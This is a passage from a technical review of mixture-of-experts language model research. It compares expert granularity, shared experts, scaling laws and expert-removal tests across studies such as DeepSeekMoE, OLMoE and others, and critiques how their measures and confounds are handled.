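where $p_e$ represents how much the model uses expert *e*. The main comparison involved four models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Activation ratio | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
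| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |

Going from 4 to 20 experts is a small-scale version of fine-grained segmentation, because each expert becomes one-fifth the size and five times as many are active. The study therefore varied expert size at a fixed budget. The ordinary model had the most features per dimension, and that figure fell with each increase in the number of experts. The ordinary model also reconstructed its input best at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, a gap that Chaudhari and colleagues call negligible and that narrowed as the number of experts grew.

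Part of this apparent support for small experts may come from how the measure is defined. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the model uses an expert and as the expert's average gate. The probabilities add up to *k*, so dividing by *k*, as the formula does, gives a true average over experts. The average gates already add up to 1, so dividing them by *k* makes the result smaller when more experts are active. If $p_e$ is the average gate, the 20-expert model would score a fifth of what the 4-expert model scores even if all their experts stored equally many features per dimension. The ambiguity does not affect the comparison between the ordinary model and the 4-expert model, since *k* is 1 in both. The finding that an MoE model has less superposition than an ordinary one is therefore more reliable than the finding that splitting experts reduces it further.

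Chaudhari and colleagues emphasize the activation ratio as the cause, but that ratio is the same with 4 experts as with 20. They varied it in a separate experiment on networks with two or three features, where they activated one expert at a time and added more experts of the same size, so the total number of parameters grew. As they changed the sparsity and importance of a feature, the ordinary network switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. With more experts, the changes were more gradual, and one expert represented the most important feature more cleanly. Because the larger models also had more capacity, this experiment cannot isolate the effect of splitting experts.

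The router's initialization strongly affected how cleanly experts represented features. In models with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues made some features count more in the loss than others. When they initially pointed each expert's router vector at a single feature, the expert learned to represent that feature cleanly, and no other. In another run, they gave the first expert the five most important features, the second expert the next five, and so on. The first expert represented four of its five features cleanly, and the other experts none of theirs. When they distributed the features at random, each expert cleanly represented only the most important one or few of its features. When all features were equally important, every expert stored its features in superposition.

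They then trained 100 larger models from each of two starting points, with 100 features and ten experts per model. When the router started from random values, 539 of the 1,000 experts represented at least one feature cleanly. When it started with groups of features assigned to the experts, 665 did. Each expert had ten dimensions but represented an average of only 0.7 features cleanly with the random start and 1.0 with the assigned start. Routing matched these features fairly well. With the random start, experts with one clean feature received 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs that contained the feature, and 67.2% of inputs that contained only that feature. With the assigned start, they received 100% of inputs that contained only that feature. The random start is the better guide to language models, because their developers do not assign subjects to experts.

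Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their results carry over to real models. Their networks have no attention, their data are artificial, and many of their experiments activate only one expert. They did not test performance on other tasks or specialization at scale. But Herbst and colleagues found that in released language models, neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward blocks, especially when routing is sparser.

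Even so, as Lasy and colleagues point out, clean neurons do not make an expert single-purpose. Their paper and the toy-model study by Chaudhari and colleagues both assume that a feature competes for space only with other features in the same expert. Chaudhari and colleagues infer that experts need less superposition, while Lasy and colleagues infer that it helps for the router to put features that rarely occur together in the same expert. The toy data cannot test the second inference because its features occur independently.

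## Training comparisons of model quality

Boix-Adsera and Rigollet's theorem implies that a layer with many small experts could compute more functions, but training may not find the useful ones. Researchers can test this by training language models that differ only in the size of their experts or in whether some are shared. For a fair comparison, all the models need the same total parameters, active parameters and training data. Otherwise, one model might do better because it is bigger or used more computation.

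### DeepSeekMoE against large experts

Dai and colleagues trained DeepSeekMoE 2B and several older designs on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The closest competitor was GShard, in which the router picks two of 16 full-size experts. The two models have the same total and active parameter counts. On test documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, GShard had a loss of 1.867 and DeepSeekMoE 1.808. DeepSeekMoE also answered 16.6% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 10.2% for GShard.

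Two larger baselines help to show how big this gap is.

| Model | Experts used per token | Expert parameters stored | Trillion operations per 2K tokens | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 2 of 16, full size | 1.89B | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63 routed, quarter size | 1.89B | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| GShard×1.5 | 2 of 16, 1.5 times full size | 2.83B | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| Dense×16 | All 16, full size | 1.89B | 24.6 | 1.806 |

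GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. Dense×16 runs all 16 blocks on every token, so Dai and colleagues treat it as the upper limit for an MoE model with this many parameters. DeepSeekMoE came within 0.002 of that limit, though they claim this closeness only for models of about 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They also trained a version with three active routed experts instead of seven, which used half as many expert parameters per token as GShard and still performed better. At a larger scale, a DeepSeekMoE model with 13.3 billion parameters clearly outperformed a GShard model with 19.8 billion.

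The 16B model used about 40% of the computation of DeepSeek 7B, an ordinary model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and performed about as well. This is good evidence for MoE models in general, but it cannot show how much small experts or shared experts contributed.

The comparison with GShard changes both expert size and whether one expert is shared. To separate the two effects, Dai and colleagues started from GShard, made one expert shared, and then split the experts into halves and quarters. They kept total and active parameters the same throughout.

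| Model | Shared experts | Active routed experts | Shared part of the active expert parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 0 | 2 of 16 | 0 |
| One expert shared | 1 | 1 of 15 | 1/2 |
| Split into halves | 1 | 3 of 31 | 1/4 |
| Split into quarters | 1 | 7 of 63 | 1/8 |

Sharing an expert improved results on most of the benchmarks, and each split improved overall performance further. But splitting also made the shared expert smaller (last column), so some of the improvement might have come from giving the router control over more of the computation.

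Another DeepSeekMoE test suggests that this effect is small. The test used 64 quarter-size experts, eight of them active, and varied how many were shared. With one, two and four shared experts, the losses on the Pile were 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that adding shared experts of a fixed size tests the effect of more always-active parameters, not of having more separate experts. Here, the shared part grew from an eighth to half of the active expert parameters, and the losses differed by at most 0.005.

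The DeepSeekMoE ablations do not include a model that splits its experts into smaller ones but has no shared expert.

### OLMoE's runs and the combinations argument

While designing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues tested splitting experts into smaller ones, with no shared expert and the same total and active parameters. They first compared 8 experts, with one active, to 32 quarter-size experts, with four active. After about 130 billion training tokens, the smaller experts improved results by around 10% on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a short text, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Going from 32 to 64 experts, with eight active, added only 1–2%. Splitting therefore helps without a shared expert, but with diminishing returns.

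They then compared a model that used four of 32 routed experts with one that used a shared expert and three of 31 routed experts. The two performed similarly, but the model with the shared expert was slightly worse. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to lost flexibility. The number of possible combinations per layer falls from

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960 \quad\text{to}\quad \binom{31}{3} = 4{,}495$$

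They think that this loss of almost 90% of the combinations probably offsets any benefit from putting common knowledge in one place.

But a model may use fewer combinations than are possible. Suppose a router always used 32 experts in eight fixed teams of four and sent an eighth of the tokens to each team. The load would be perfectly balanced, but the layer would use only eight of its 35,960 possible combinations. If each team's members had equal gates, eight large experts could do everything the layer does. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure how often each combination occurs in the trained model.

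The published losses also don't track the number of combinations closely. In DeepSeekMoE, going from one shared expert to four cuts the possible combinations from about 553 million to 488,000 but raises the Pile loss by only 0.003. With two shared experts, there are about 61 million combinations, and the loss is slightly lower than with one. In OLMoE, going from 8 to 32 experts multiplies the number of combinations by 4,495, and going from 32 to 64 multiplies it by about 123,000, but the second increase helped much less.

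More combinations can even be a disadvantage in theory. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper bound on the error of a simplified MoE model trained on *n* examples. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{P}{n} + \frac{L\,\ell\,K\log(eN/K)}{n}$$

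Here ε is how far the best available model is from the true function, *P* is the number of active parameters, *L* is the number of layers and ℓ is the number of tokens in each input. The last term comes from counting every possible routing pattern. Going from 4 active experts out of 32 to 8 out of 64 doubles this term, because *K* doubles while *N*/*K* stays the same. Splitting experts may reduce ε, but the model then has more routing choices to learn from the same data. The bound covers the worst case, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki expects it to be loose because trained routers may use far fewer patterns than are possible.

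Muennighoff and colleagues still see merit in activating some experts more often than others, or even always. They would prefer the model to learn which experts these should be, but the load-balancing penalty discourages uneven use.

### How small experts should be

Later studies split experts further but define granularity in different ways. The table below therefore gives the number of neurons in each expert as a fraction of the number in an ordinary feed-forward block, assuming that an ordinary block has four neurons for every number in a token's vector.

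| Study | Expert sizes compared | Best size | Active routed experts at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 1 to 1/4 | 1/4, the smallest | 7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1 to 1/8 | 1/8, the smallest | 8 |
| Tian and colleagues | 1/4 to 1/32 | 1/16 to 1/24 | 8 to 12 |
| Liew and colleagues, smaller model | 1/4 to 1/64 | 1/32 | 16 |
| Liew and colleagues, larger model | 1/4 to 1/64 | 1/16 | 8 |

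The smallest experts in the DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE comparisons were larger than the expert sizes that performed best in the later studies. This explains why neither paper found a point at which splitting experts further reduced model quality.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) varied the number of experts from 32, with two active, to 512, with 32 active, so the activation ratio stayed at 1/16. It kept the model's depth, width, total parameters and active parameters fixed and used no shared experts. The paper defines granularity as the length of the token's vector divided by the number of neurons in an expert. Loss was lowest at granularity 8 in a model with about 118 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and at granularity 4 in one with about 1.9 billion.

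| Granularity | Expert size | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2.995 | 2.334 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 2.966 | 2.320 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2.960 | 2.297 |
| 8 | 1/32 | 2.945 | 2.304 |
| 16 | 1/64 | 2.951 | 2.310 |

Liew and colleagues say that training the same model from different random starting points changes the loss by around 0.4%. Going from granularity 1 to the best setting lowered the loss by about 1.7% in the smaller model and 1.6% in the larger one, so that improvement is probably real. But going from 8 to 16 in the smaller model and from 4 to 8 in the larger one raised the loss by only 0.21% and 0.29%, less than the variation between starting points. These runs are therefore better evidence that splitting stops helping than that it starts to hurt, and they cannot establish that larger models need coarser experts.

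By the same 0.4% standard, the gap of about 3% between DeepSeekMoE and GShard is large. The differences among DeepSeekMoE models with one, two and four shared experts are too small to interpret, although the amount of noise may differ between the two setups.

Liew and colleagues also found that a design with 8 of 128 experts active had a lower loss than one with 16 of 256 active and the same total parameters. This is not evidence against small experts, because the experts' size relative to the token's vector was the same in both designs. The rest of the model had to shrink to make room for more experts, and the active share of the parameters fell from 10% to about 8%, so the design with more experts used less computation per token.

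*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group that trained over 300 models, provides more evidence for a limit on splitting. To test expert size, the researchers raised the number of experts from 64 to 512 while keeping the computation per token, the activation ratio and the share of shared experts constant. They had already worked out suitable learning rates and batch sizes for each compute budget. At every budget, the loss first fell as experts became smaller and then rose again.

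This contradicts a 2024 scaling law by Ludziejewski and colleagues, in which smaller experts always reduce the loss. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of smaller experts, separate training settings for each budget and a less sparse starting model. Muennighoff and colleagues considered the 2024 law, which recommended 256 experts for OLMoE's compute budget. They kept 64, partly because they planned to train on far more data than the law assumes.

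Poor routing may partly explain why splitting stops helping. When Tian and colleagues made the load-balancing penalty ten times weaker, the best expert size rose to between 1/12 and 1/16 of an ordinary block. They argue that a router that distributes tokens badly cannot make good use of many specialized experts.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, also found a limit, in 446 training runs at the Chinese company Tencent. For fixed total and active parameters, they model the effect of the number of active experts *G*, including shared ones, as

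$$L(G) = eG + \frac{f}{G} + \tau$$

where *e*, *f* and τ are fitted constants. The second term falls as experts become smaller and more numerous, and the first term rises. The loss is lowest at $G = \sqrt{f/e}$, which is about 6.8 and, according to their law, does not depend on the size of the model or the amount of data. Liew and colleagues' best models had 8 and 16 active experts, so the exact number is less certain than the law suggests.

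### How much computation to share

The two large studies favour including a shared expert. Tian and colleagues replaced between 0 and 83.3% of the active routed experts with shared ones, keeping the total number of active experts fixed. Loss was usually lowest when the shared portion was small but above zero. The best share was 16.7% for smaller training budgets and 8.3% for budgets above 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so they recommend one shared expert for large models. They also say that sharing matters much less than the activation ratio.

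OLMoE's shared expert made up 25% of its active experts, well above the share that Tian and colleagues recommend for large budgets. A smaller share might have done better, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

Zhao and colleagues call shared experts "essential" and report that models with them did significantly better than models without. They describe the effect of the share *S* with a parabola whose lowest point is at 31%. For most common designs, a share of 13% raises the loss by less than 0.001. A parabola rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point, so with no shared experts the predicted increase is less than

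$$0.001 \times \left(\frac{0.31}{0.31-0.13}\right)^2 \approx 0.003$$

The law's average error in predicting the loss is about 0.006, twice as large. Unless the runs without shared experts did much worse than the curve predicts, "essential" is too strong.

Two smaller experiments also favour sharing, but they resemble ordinary training less. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained MoE layers to copy one layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model. With 256 active neurons, all in routed experts, the copy left 2.97% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained, compared with 2.28% when half of the neurons were always active. The test shows that sharing helps to reproduce what an ordinary feed-forward block has already learned, which may differ from what an MoE layer would learn from scratch.

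*FineRMoE* (2026) reports that removing the shared expert from a fine-grained model led to poor convergence. The model started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense language model, and trained for only 10 billion more tokens. Removing the expert may also have reduced the computation per token, so this result is weak evidence about whether shared experts help when the amount of computation per token is fixed.

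Overall, splitting large experts into smaller ones clearly improves model quality, while adding shared experts helps at most slightly once the experts are small. The next section covers matched runs from October 2026 with and without shared experts.

### Better models without specialized experts

More specialized experts would explain DeepSeekMoE's lower loss, because they would store fewer copies of the same knowledge, leaving room for other knowledge.

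But Boix-Adsera and Rigollet's theorem gives a reason to expect better predictions with small experts even if no expert means anything by itself. Small experts should reduce the loss under either explanation, so we cannot tell which is right by measuring the loss.

Pile loss does not measure how specialized a model's experts are, as two of Dai and colleagues' baselines show. GShard×1.5 has the same loss as DeepSeekMoE but uses 16 large experts instead of 64 small ones. Dense×16 has the lowest loss but no router, so its blocks have no routing selectivity.

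## Tests that remove or replace experts

If an expert holds knowledge that no other expert has, the model should predict text less well when researchers take that expert away. The result depends on what happens to the tokens that the expert would have processed. Researchers have used three procedures:

- *Zeroing* sets the expert's output to zero and leaves the rest of the layer alone. The rise in loss measures how much the model relies on that output.
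- *Masking* hides the expert from the router, which picks the next-ranked expert instead. The rise in loss measures how well the substitute does the same job.
- *Random routing* ignores the router's scores in one layer and picks experts at random. The rise in loss measures how much it matters which experts process a token.

These procedures can give different results. If an expert outputs almost nothing for a token, zeroing it is harmless, but masking it may do damage because the expert that replaces it outputs something unhelpful.

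### DeepSeekMoE's disabling tests

Dai and colleagues used masking to compare DeepSeekMoE 2B with GShard×1.5, the model with 16 large experts and the same Pile loss of 1.808. For each token, they masked a fraction of the routed experts, starting with those the router ranked highest, and let the model choose its usual number from the rest. As the fraction grew, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster. They conclude that its routed experts are less redundant and that each is "more irreplaceable".

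Masking equal fractions of the routed experts is a reasonable way to compare models with different numbers of experts. Masking an eighth, for example, removes both experts that GShard×1.5 would have used and all seven routed experts that DeepSeekMoE would have used. DeepSeekMoE is more sensitive to masking even though it keeps its shared expert throughout, which should soften the damage.

But the two models differ in both expert size and sharing, so the test cannot show whether size or sharing makes experts harder to replace. GShard×1.5 also has 50% more expert parameters, so it likely has some spare capacity.

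The gates complicate the comparison further. In the earlier example with four experts, the two active ones had gates of 0.64 and 0.24. If a researcher masks the top expert and keeps the original affinities, the next two have gates of 0.24 and 0.09. Masking then replaces an expert and also reduces the routed experts' combined weight, here from 0.88 to 0.33. The reduction is larger when the router concentrates more weight on the top expert, so DeepSeekMoE might be more sensitive to masking partly because its router does this more.

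Dai and colleagues also disabled DeepSeekMoE's shared expert and activated one more routed expert in its place. The loss on the Pile rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is worse than the 2.060 of an ordinary 0.2-billion-parameter model they trained on the same data. They concluded that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack.

That conclusion is fair for this trained model, but the test is weak evidence about whether a model needs a shared expert. Every other part of DeepSeekMoE was trained with the shared expert's output always present, and, as noted earlier, the substitute's gate may be very small. A model trained without a shared expert would have stored the same knowledge elsewhere. OLMoE's developers trained such a model, and it did slightly better than its counterpart with a shared expert.

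Another test by Dai and colleagues suggests that a token's lower-ranked experts matter much less than its top-ranked ones. When they cut the active routed experts from seven to four without retraining, the loss rose by only about 0.06, to roughly GShard's level of 1.867. They take this as a sign that DeepSeekMoE needs only a few experts to supply the relevant knowledge.

*MoE Lens* (2026) found that in a DeepSeekMoE model with six active routed experts, the top-ranked expert's output, combined with the residual stream, gave nearly the same next-token prediction as all six. Using only that expert raised perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) moderately. The study also reports a very high cosine similarity between the one-expert and six-expert vectors, but this is weaker evidence because both contain the same residual stream. If the stream is much longer than the layer's update, the two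 vectors will point in nearly the same direction whatever the experts do.

### Matched models with and without shared experts

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, come much closer to isolating the effect of shared experts. They trained two models, each with 498 million parameters, 121 million of them active. Each MoE layer has 66 experts, each about an eighth the size of an ordinary block, and uses eight per token. In one model, the router picks all eight. In the other, two experts are shared and the router picks six of the remaining 64. The researchers tested both models after 20%, 50% and 100% of training.

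They first zeroed one expert at a time. In the model with shared experts, zeroing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than zeroing a routed one at all three stages. Some gap is inevitable because a shared expert processes every token, while each routed expert processes only 6/64 of them, or about 9%, under an even load. Zeroing a shared expert therefore affects about 11 times as many tokens. The result shows that the model depends heavily on its shared experts, but not whether sharing makes the routed ones easier or harder to replace.

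Random routing is more informative about that. Li and colleagues replaced the router's choice with a uniformly random one in a single layer, measured the relative rise in perplexity, and repeated this for every layer. They call the result routing criticality:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{learned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{learned}}}$$

In the early and middle layers, random routing did much less harm to the model with shared experts than to the one without. The harm to the model with shared experts also hardly grew between 20% and 50% of training, whereas in the other model it grew steadily over training, as it should if experts are becoming less alike. Li and colleagues conclude that shared experts slow the specialization of routing. Dai and colleagues had expected them to let the routed experts specialize more.

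The other two measures look at the layer's output instead of the model's perplexity. *Expert variance* is how far the output moves when a single routed expert takes the place of the whole selected set. If $h$ is the layer's normal output, *R* the number of routed experts and $\tilde h_e$ the sum of the shared experts' outputs and that of routed expert *e*, then

$$\mathrm{ExpertVar} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{e=1}^{R}\frac{\lVert \tilde h_e - h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

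It was lower in every layer of the model with shared experts.

*Router variance* is how much the output changes when the model draws experts at random in proportion to the router's own probabilities. Li and colleagues drew 256 sets of experts for each token, computed the output $\hat h(m)$ for each set, and compared it with the average output $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{RouterVar} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{m=1}^{256}\frac{\lVert \hat h(m) - \bar h\rVert^2}{\lVert \bar h\rVert^2}$$

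Shared experts reduced this by a factor of about ten. The pattern was the same when they made the draws more or less random.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as an exploration problem. During training, a router must learn which combinations of experts suit which tokens. If the shared experts supply most of the output, every combination gives nearly the same result, so the router has little to learn from. Small experts make this worse by adding more combinations to search.

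### How far these findings depend on the gates

The models in this study weight their experts as DeepSeekMoE does, with unnormalized gates for routed experts and no gates for shared ones. Expert variance is especially sensitive to this weighting because that measure gives the single routed expert a weight of 1, which no routed expert has in the real model.

Suppose that every expert in a layer, shared or routed, outputs the same vector *v*, and that the active gates sum to 0.2. It then makes no difference which experts the router picks. Without shared experts, the layer's output is 0.2*v*, the output with a single expert at full weight is *v*, and expert variance is (0.8/0.2)² = 16. With two shared experts, the layer's output is 2.2*v*, the output with a single routed expert at full weight is 3*v*, and expert variance is (0.8/2.2)², or about 0.13. Expert variance falls by a factor of about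 120 even though the experts are identical in both layers. If the gates summed to one, it would be zero in both.

Li and colleagues also prove that, if the gates sum to one, no routing policy can change the output by more than *R* times the expert variance, relative to the output's squared length. Under this condition, any routed output is a weighted average of the single-expert outputs, so it cannot be further from $h$ than the furthest of them. The models they trained do not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover them.

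Router variance has a simpler weakness, which is that shared experts can lower it even if the routed experts differ from one another as much as before. The shared experts' output is the same in all 256 draws, so it cancels in the numerator but still lengthens the average output in the denominator. If it makes the average output 3.2 times as long, router variance falls tenfold. The tenfold drop therefore shows that routed experts have less influence on the layer's output, which is what matters for the argument about exploration, but it is not evidence that their knowledge overlaps more.

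Random routing avoids these problems because it measures perplexity, but it cannot distinguish routed experts that are interchangeable from those that have little effect on the output. The result also depends on the gates given to the randomly chosen experts. If those experts keep the router's own affinities, most of them will have very small gates, and the test will nearly switch off the routed part of the layer.

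*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) uses a replacement test that avoids this. It shuffles the rows of one layer's router matrix, so that the tokens meant for one expert all go to another. The wrong expert gets the gate value the right one would have had. In the study's 15-billion-parameter models, shuffling the router in any layer raised perplexity to some extent, so their experts were not fully interchangeable. Applying this test to Li and colleagues' two models would help separate overlap from low influence.

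Li and colleagues' findings apply most directly to designs with unnormalized gates, such as DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. The imbalance may be much smaller in models that normalize and rescale their gates, as DeepSeek-V3 does, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

### Whether extra active experts help

Li and colleagues tested whether weaker exploration affects quality by training models at four scales with 6, 8 or 10 active experts, including the two shared experts in models that have them. Activating more experts should lower perplexity, and the table shows how far it fell between 6 and 10 active experts.

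| Total parameters | Fall in perplexity without shared experts | Fall in perplexity with two shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 2.23 | 0.29 |
| 498M | 1.32 | −0.03 |
| 625M | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 2.4B | 0.87 | −0.03 |

With 6 active experts, the models with shared experts were better. With 10, their advantage had shrunk or disappeared.

Liew and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.4% between random starting points. In the 498M model, which has a perplexity of about 28, that variation would change perplexity by about 0.4. By this rough standard, all four gains without shared experts are real, but the gains with shared experts are distinguishable from zero only in the 625M model. The two negative values are too small to show that extra experts did harm.

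Comparisons between the two columns are inexact. The training software has to divide routed experts evenly among GPUs, and 66 or 130 experts cannot be divided evenly among four. Li and colleagues therefore trained the models without shared experts on a different number of GPUs, which changed the batch size, though the amount of training data was about the same. The difference in batch size affects comparisons between the designs at a given number of active experts more than it affects the gain within one design.

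The experiment also doesn't test fine-grained segmentation, because the experts stayed the same size. The models with 10 active experts therefore used more computation per token than those with 6.

The results also don't establish that exploration is the cause. In the models with 64 routed experts, going from 6 to 10 active experts, including the two shared ones, raises the number of possible combinations from 635,376 to 4.4 billion. The counterparts without shared experts have 91 million and 211 billion, so their routers have more combinations to search at both settings, yet they benefit more from activating extra experts. Li and colleagues' account could still be right if shared experts weaken exploration more than they shrink the search. A simpler possible explanation is that an extra routed expert adds little because its output gets a small gate weight, while the two shared experts' outputs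 get full weight.

Li and colleagues tried to increase exploration directly by sampling experts in proportion to the router's probabilities while training the 100M model, but perplexity rose from 54.78 to 55.74. They attribute this to the instability that random sampling brings to training.

Their own remedy, MirrorMoE, reduces the number of combinations to search. For each token, it mixes the router's usual probabilities with a second set, computed by reversing the sign of every score. The layer therefore selects some of the experts with the lowest scores, but it weights their outputs by the usual probabilities, which are close to zero. In effect, fewer experts are active, and the number varies by token. The second set's share of the mix starts at 40% and falls to zero by the end of training.

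In models with shared experts, MirrorMoE lowered perplexity at all four scales, from 54.78 to 51.77 in the smallest model and from 21.17 to 20.50 in the largest. It also restored the benefit of activating more experts, and the models with shared experts then outperformed those without in every case tested. In models without shared experts, it changed perplexity by less than 0.1 at three scales and lowered it by 0.78 at the smallest. So shared experts may be a problem only under ordinary training.

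### Knocking out one expert among few or many

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing experts from models that vary in expert size and have no shared experts. The test is part of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, which is mainly about what happens when developers run out of text and train on the same text repeatedly. They zeroed each expert in turn, left the router and the other gates unchanged, and measured the loss on 16,384 tokens of web text. They report the median rise in loss over all experts and layers as a measure of specialization.

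The rise was larger in models with fewer experts. Jha and colleagues say it is "unaffected by expert granularity". In the appendix, they more cautiously report "no clear effect" of changing expert size along with the number of active experts.

This seems to contradict the claim that small experts are harder to replace, but the appendix shows that the models differed in more than expert size. The models always activate enough experts to make up one ordinary feed-forward block, so halving the size of the experts doubles the number that are active. The study kept 64 experts per layer at every size, so the models with smaller experts had fewer total parameters, and each expert processed a larger share of the tokens. The last two columns of the table show what an equal rise in loss would mean across these models, with the lowest value in each column set to 1.

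| Expert size | Active experts | Tokens per expert, if the load is even | Cost per parameter removed | Cost per token affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 of 64 | 3.1% | 1 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 4 of 64 | 6.3% | 2 | 8 |
| 1/8 | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 4 | 4 |
| 1/16 | 16 of 64 | 25% | 8 | 2 |
| 1/32 | 32 of 64 | 50% | 16 | 1 |

Removing one of the smallest experts in the table does about as much harm as removing one of the largest. The harm is 16 times as great per parameter, but only 1/16 as great per token processed. Since every expert in the table does 1/64 of the layer's computation, a unit of computation is about as valuable in a small expert as in a large one.

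The effect of the number of experts has a similar explanation. An expert in a layer of 16 does 1/16 of the layer's computation, and one in a layer of 128 does 1/128. Removing an expert from the 16-expert layer should therefore reduce the model's performance more, even if neither expert stores unique knowledge.

The study includes some pairs of models that differ only in how finely their experts are split. In one pair, the first model has 16 quarter-size experts, four of them active, and the second has 64 experts a quarter of that size, 16 of them active. Both have 114 million parameters. The reported pattern implies that removing one of the smaller experts harms the model less, but this is expected because it is a quarter as large. If removing it does more than a quarter as much harm, splitting has made each unit of computation harder to replace. The ratio between the two effects would be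 more useful for judging DeepSeekMoE's claim than the comparison the study makes.

The models are also small, with about 80 million active parameters and 1.6 billion training tokens. The sample of text was short, so an expert that processes 3% of the sample's tokens received only about 500.

In the study's tests with repeated data, experts became harder to replace as the model got worse, so greater damage from removing an expert should not be taken as a good sign. Going from fresh text to 32 repetitions increased that damage by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts and 2.3 in models with 128. Over the same range, the loss of a model with 64 experts on unseen web text rose from 4.61 to 6.05. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced both the damage from removing an expert and the harm from repetition.

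### Costs that an average hides

Even a well-designed removal test usually reports an average, and most tokens may not need any particular expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed OLMoE's active experts from one layer at a time, starting with those with the largest gates. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in the five layers they tested among the first ten, and by 0.431 in the last layer.

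The median rise in loss was below 0.02 even in the last layer. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in that layer, the loss rose by at least 2.63, which means the model gave the correct next token at most about a fourteenth of its former probability.

The small averages do not mean that OLMoE could run with one expert per layer. The other layers were intact and may have made up for the missing outputs. Engmann and colleagues also measured only the prediction at the token where they removed the experts, so they would have missed any harm to later predictions.

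They also checked whether routing statistics can replace removal tests. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they ranked experts by four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and how large its outputs are. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and then, separately, the lowest-ranked one. None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm in any layer they tested.

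An average over general text can also hide the effect of removing an expert that handles a narrow subject. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested a model with over a thousand experts per layer. On prompts about time, blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of the relevant output by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. In general text, few tokens would use the time expert, so removing it might change the average very little.

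Removing one expert at a time misses duplicates, such as the two newspaper experts in the hypothetical layer described earlier. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a possible example in OLMoE. On a task about capital cities, the model still ranked the correct answer first after the researchers blocked its five most-used experts. With ten blocked, its score fell from 1.0 to 0.76. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has shared experts, blocking ten lowered the score on a task about birthplaces only from 0.85 to 0.81. Shared experts may have helped, but the researchers credit the model's greater depth. The two results also come from different tasks.

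### What each comparison isolates

Tests on released models also gave a result that is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' findings. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied random routing to single layers in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.6 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which both have shared experts. It fell by 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has none. If shared experts make the router's choices matter less, accuracy should have fallen most in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

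The findings may not conflict, since Li and colleagues saw the effect of sharing in early and middle layers, while Huang and colleagues tested only the deeper half. Their three models also differ in size, training data and many other ways.

| Study | What differs between the models | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Expert size, sharing, total and active expert parameters | Loss before the test, training data |
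| Li and colleagues | Sharing, batch size | Expert size, total and active parameters |
| Jha and colleagues, models with 64 experts | Expert size, number active, total parameters | Active parameters, absence of shared experts |
| Huang and colleagues | Almost everything | The test |

Li and colleagues' runs are the best evidence on sharing, and they count against the idea that shared experts make the choice among routed experts matter more. Dai and colleagues' masking test supports that idea, but the smaller experts could explain its result, even if sharing had no effect or the opposite effect. Jha and colleagues' knockout results do not support this explanation, but they hardly refute it either, because Jha and colleagues removed one expert at a time, while Dai and colleagues masked several at once. Several small experts may together hold knowledge that none of them holds alone.

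Settling the question would require removal tests on four models with the same total and active parameter counts: one with large experts, one with small experts, and a version of each with a shared expert. None of these studies ran such tests.

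## Load balancing as a rival explanation

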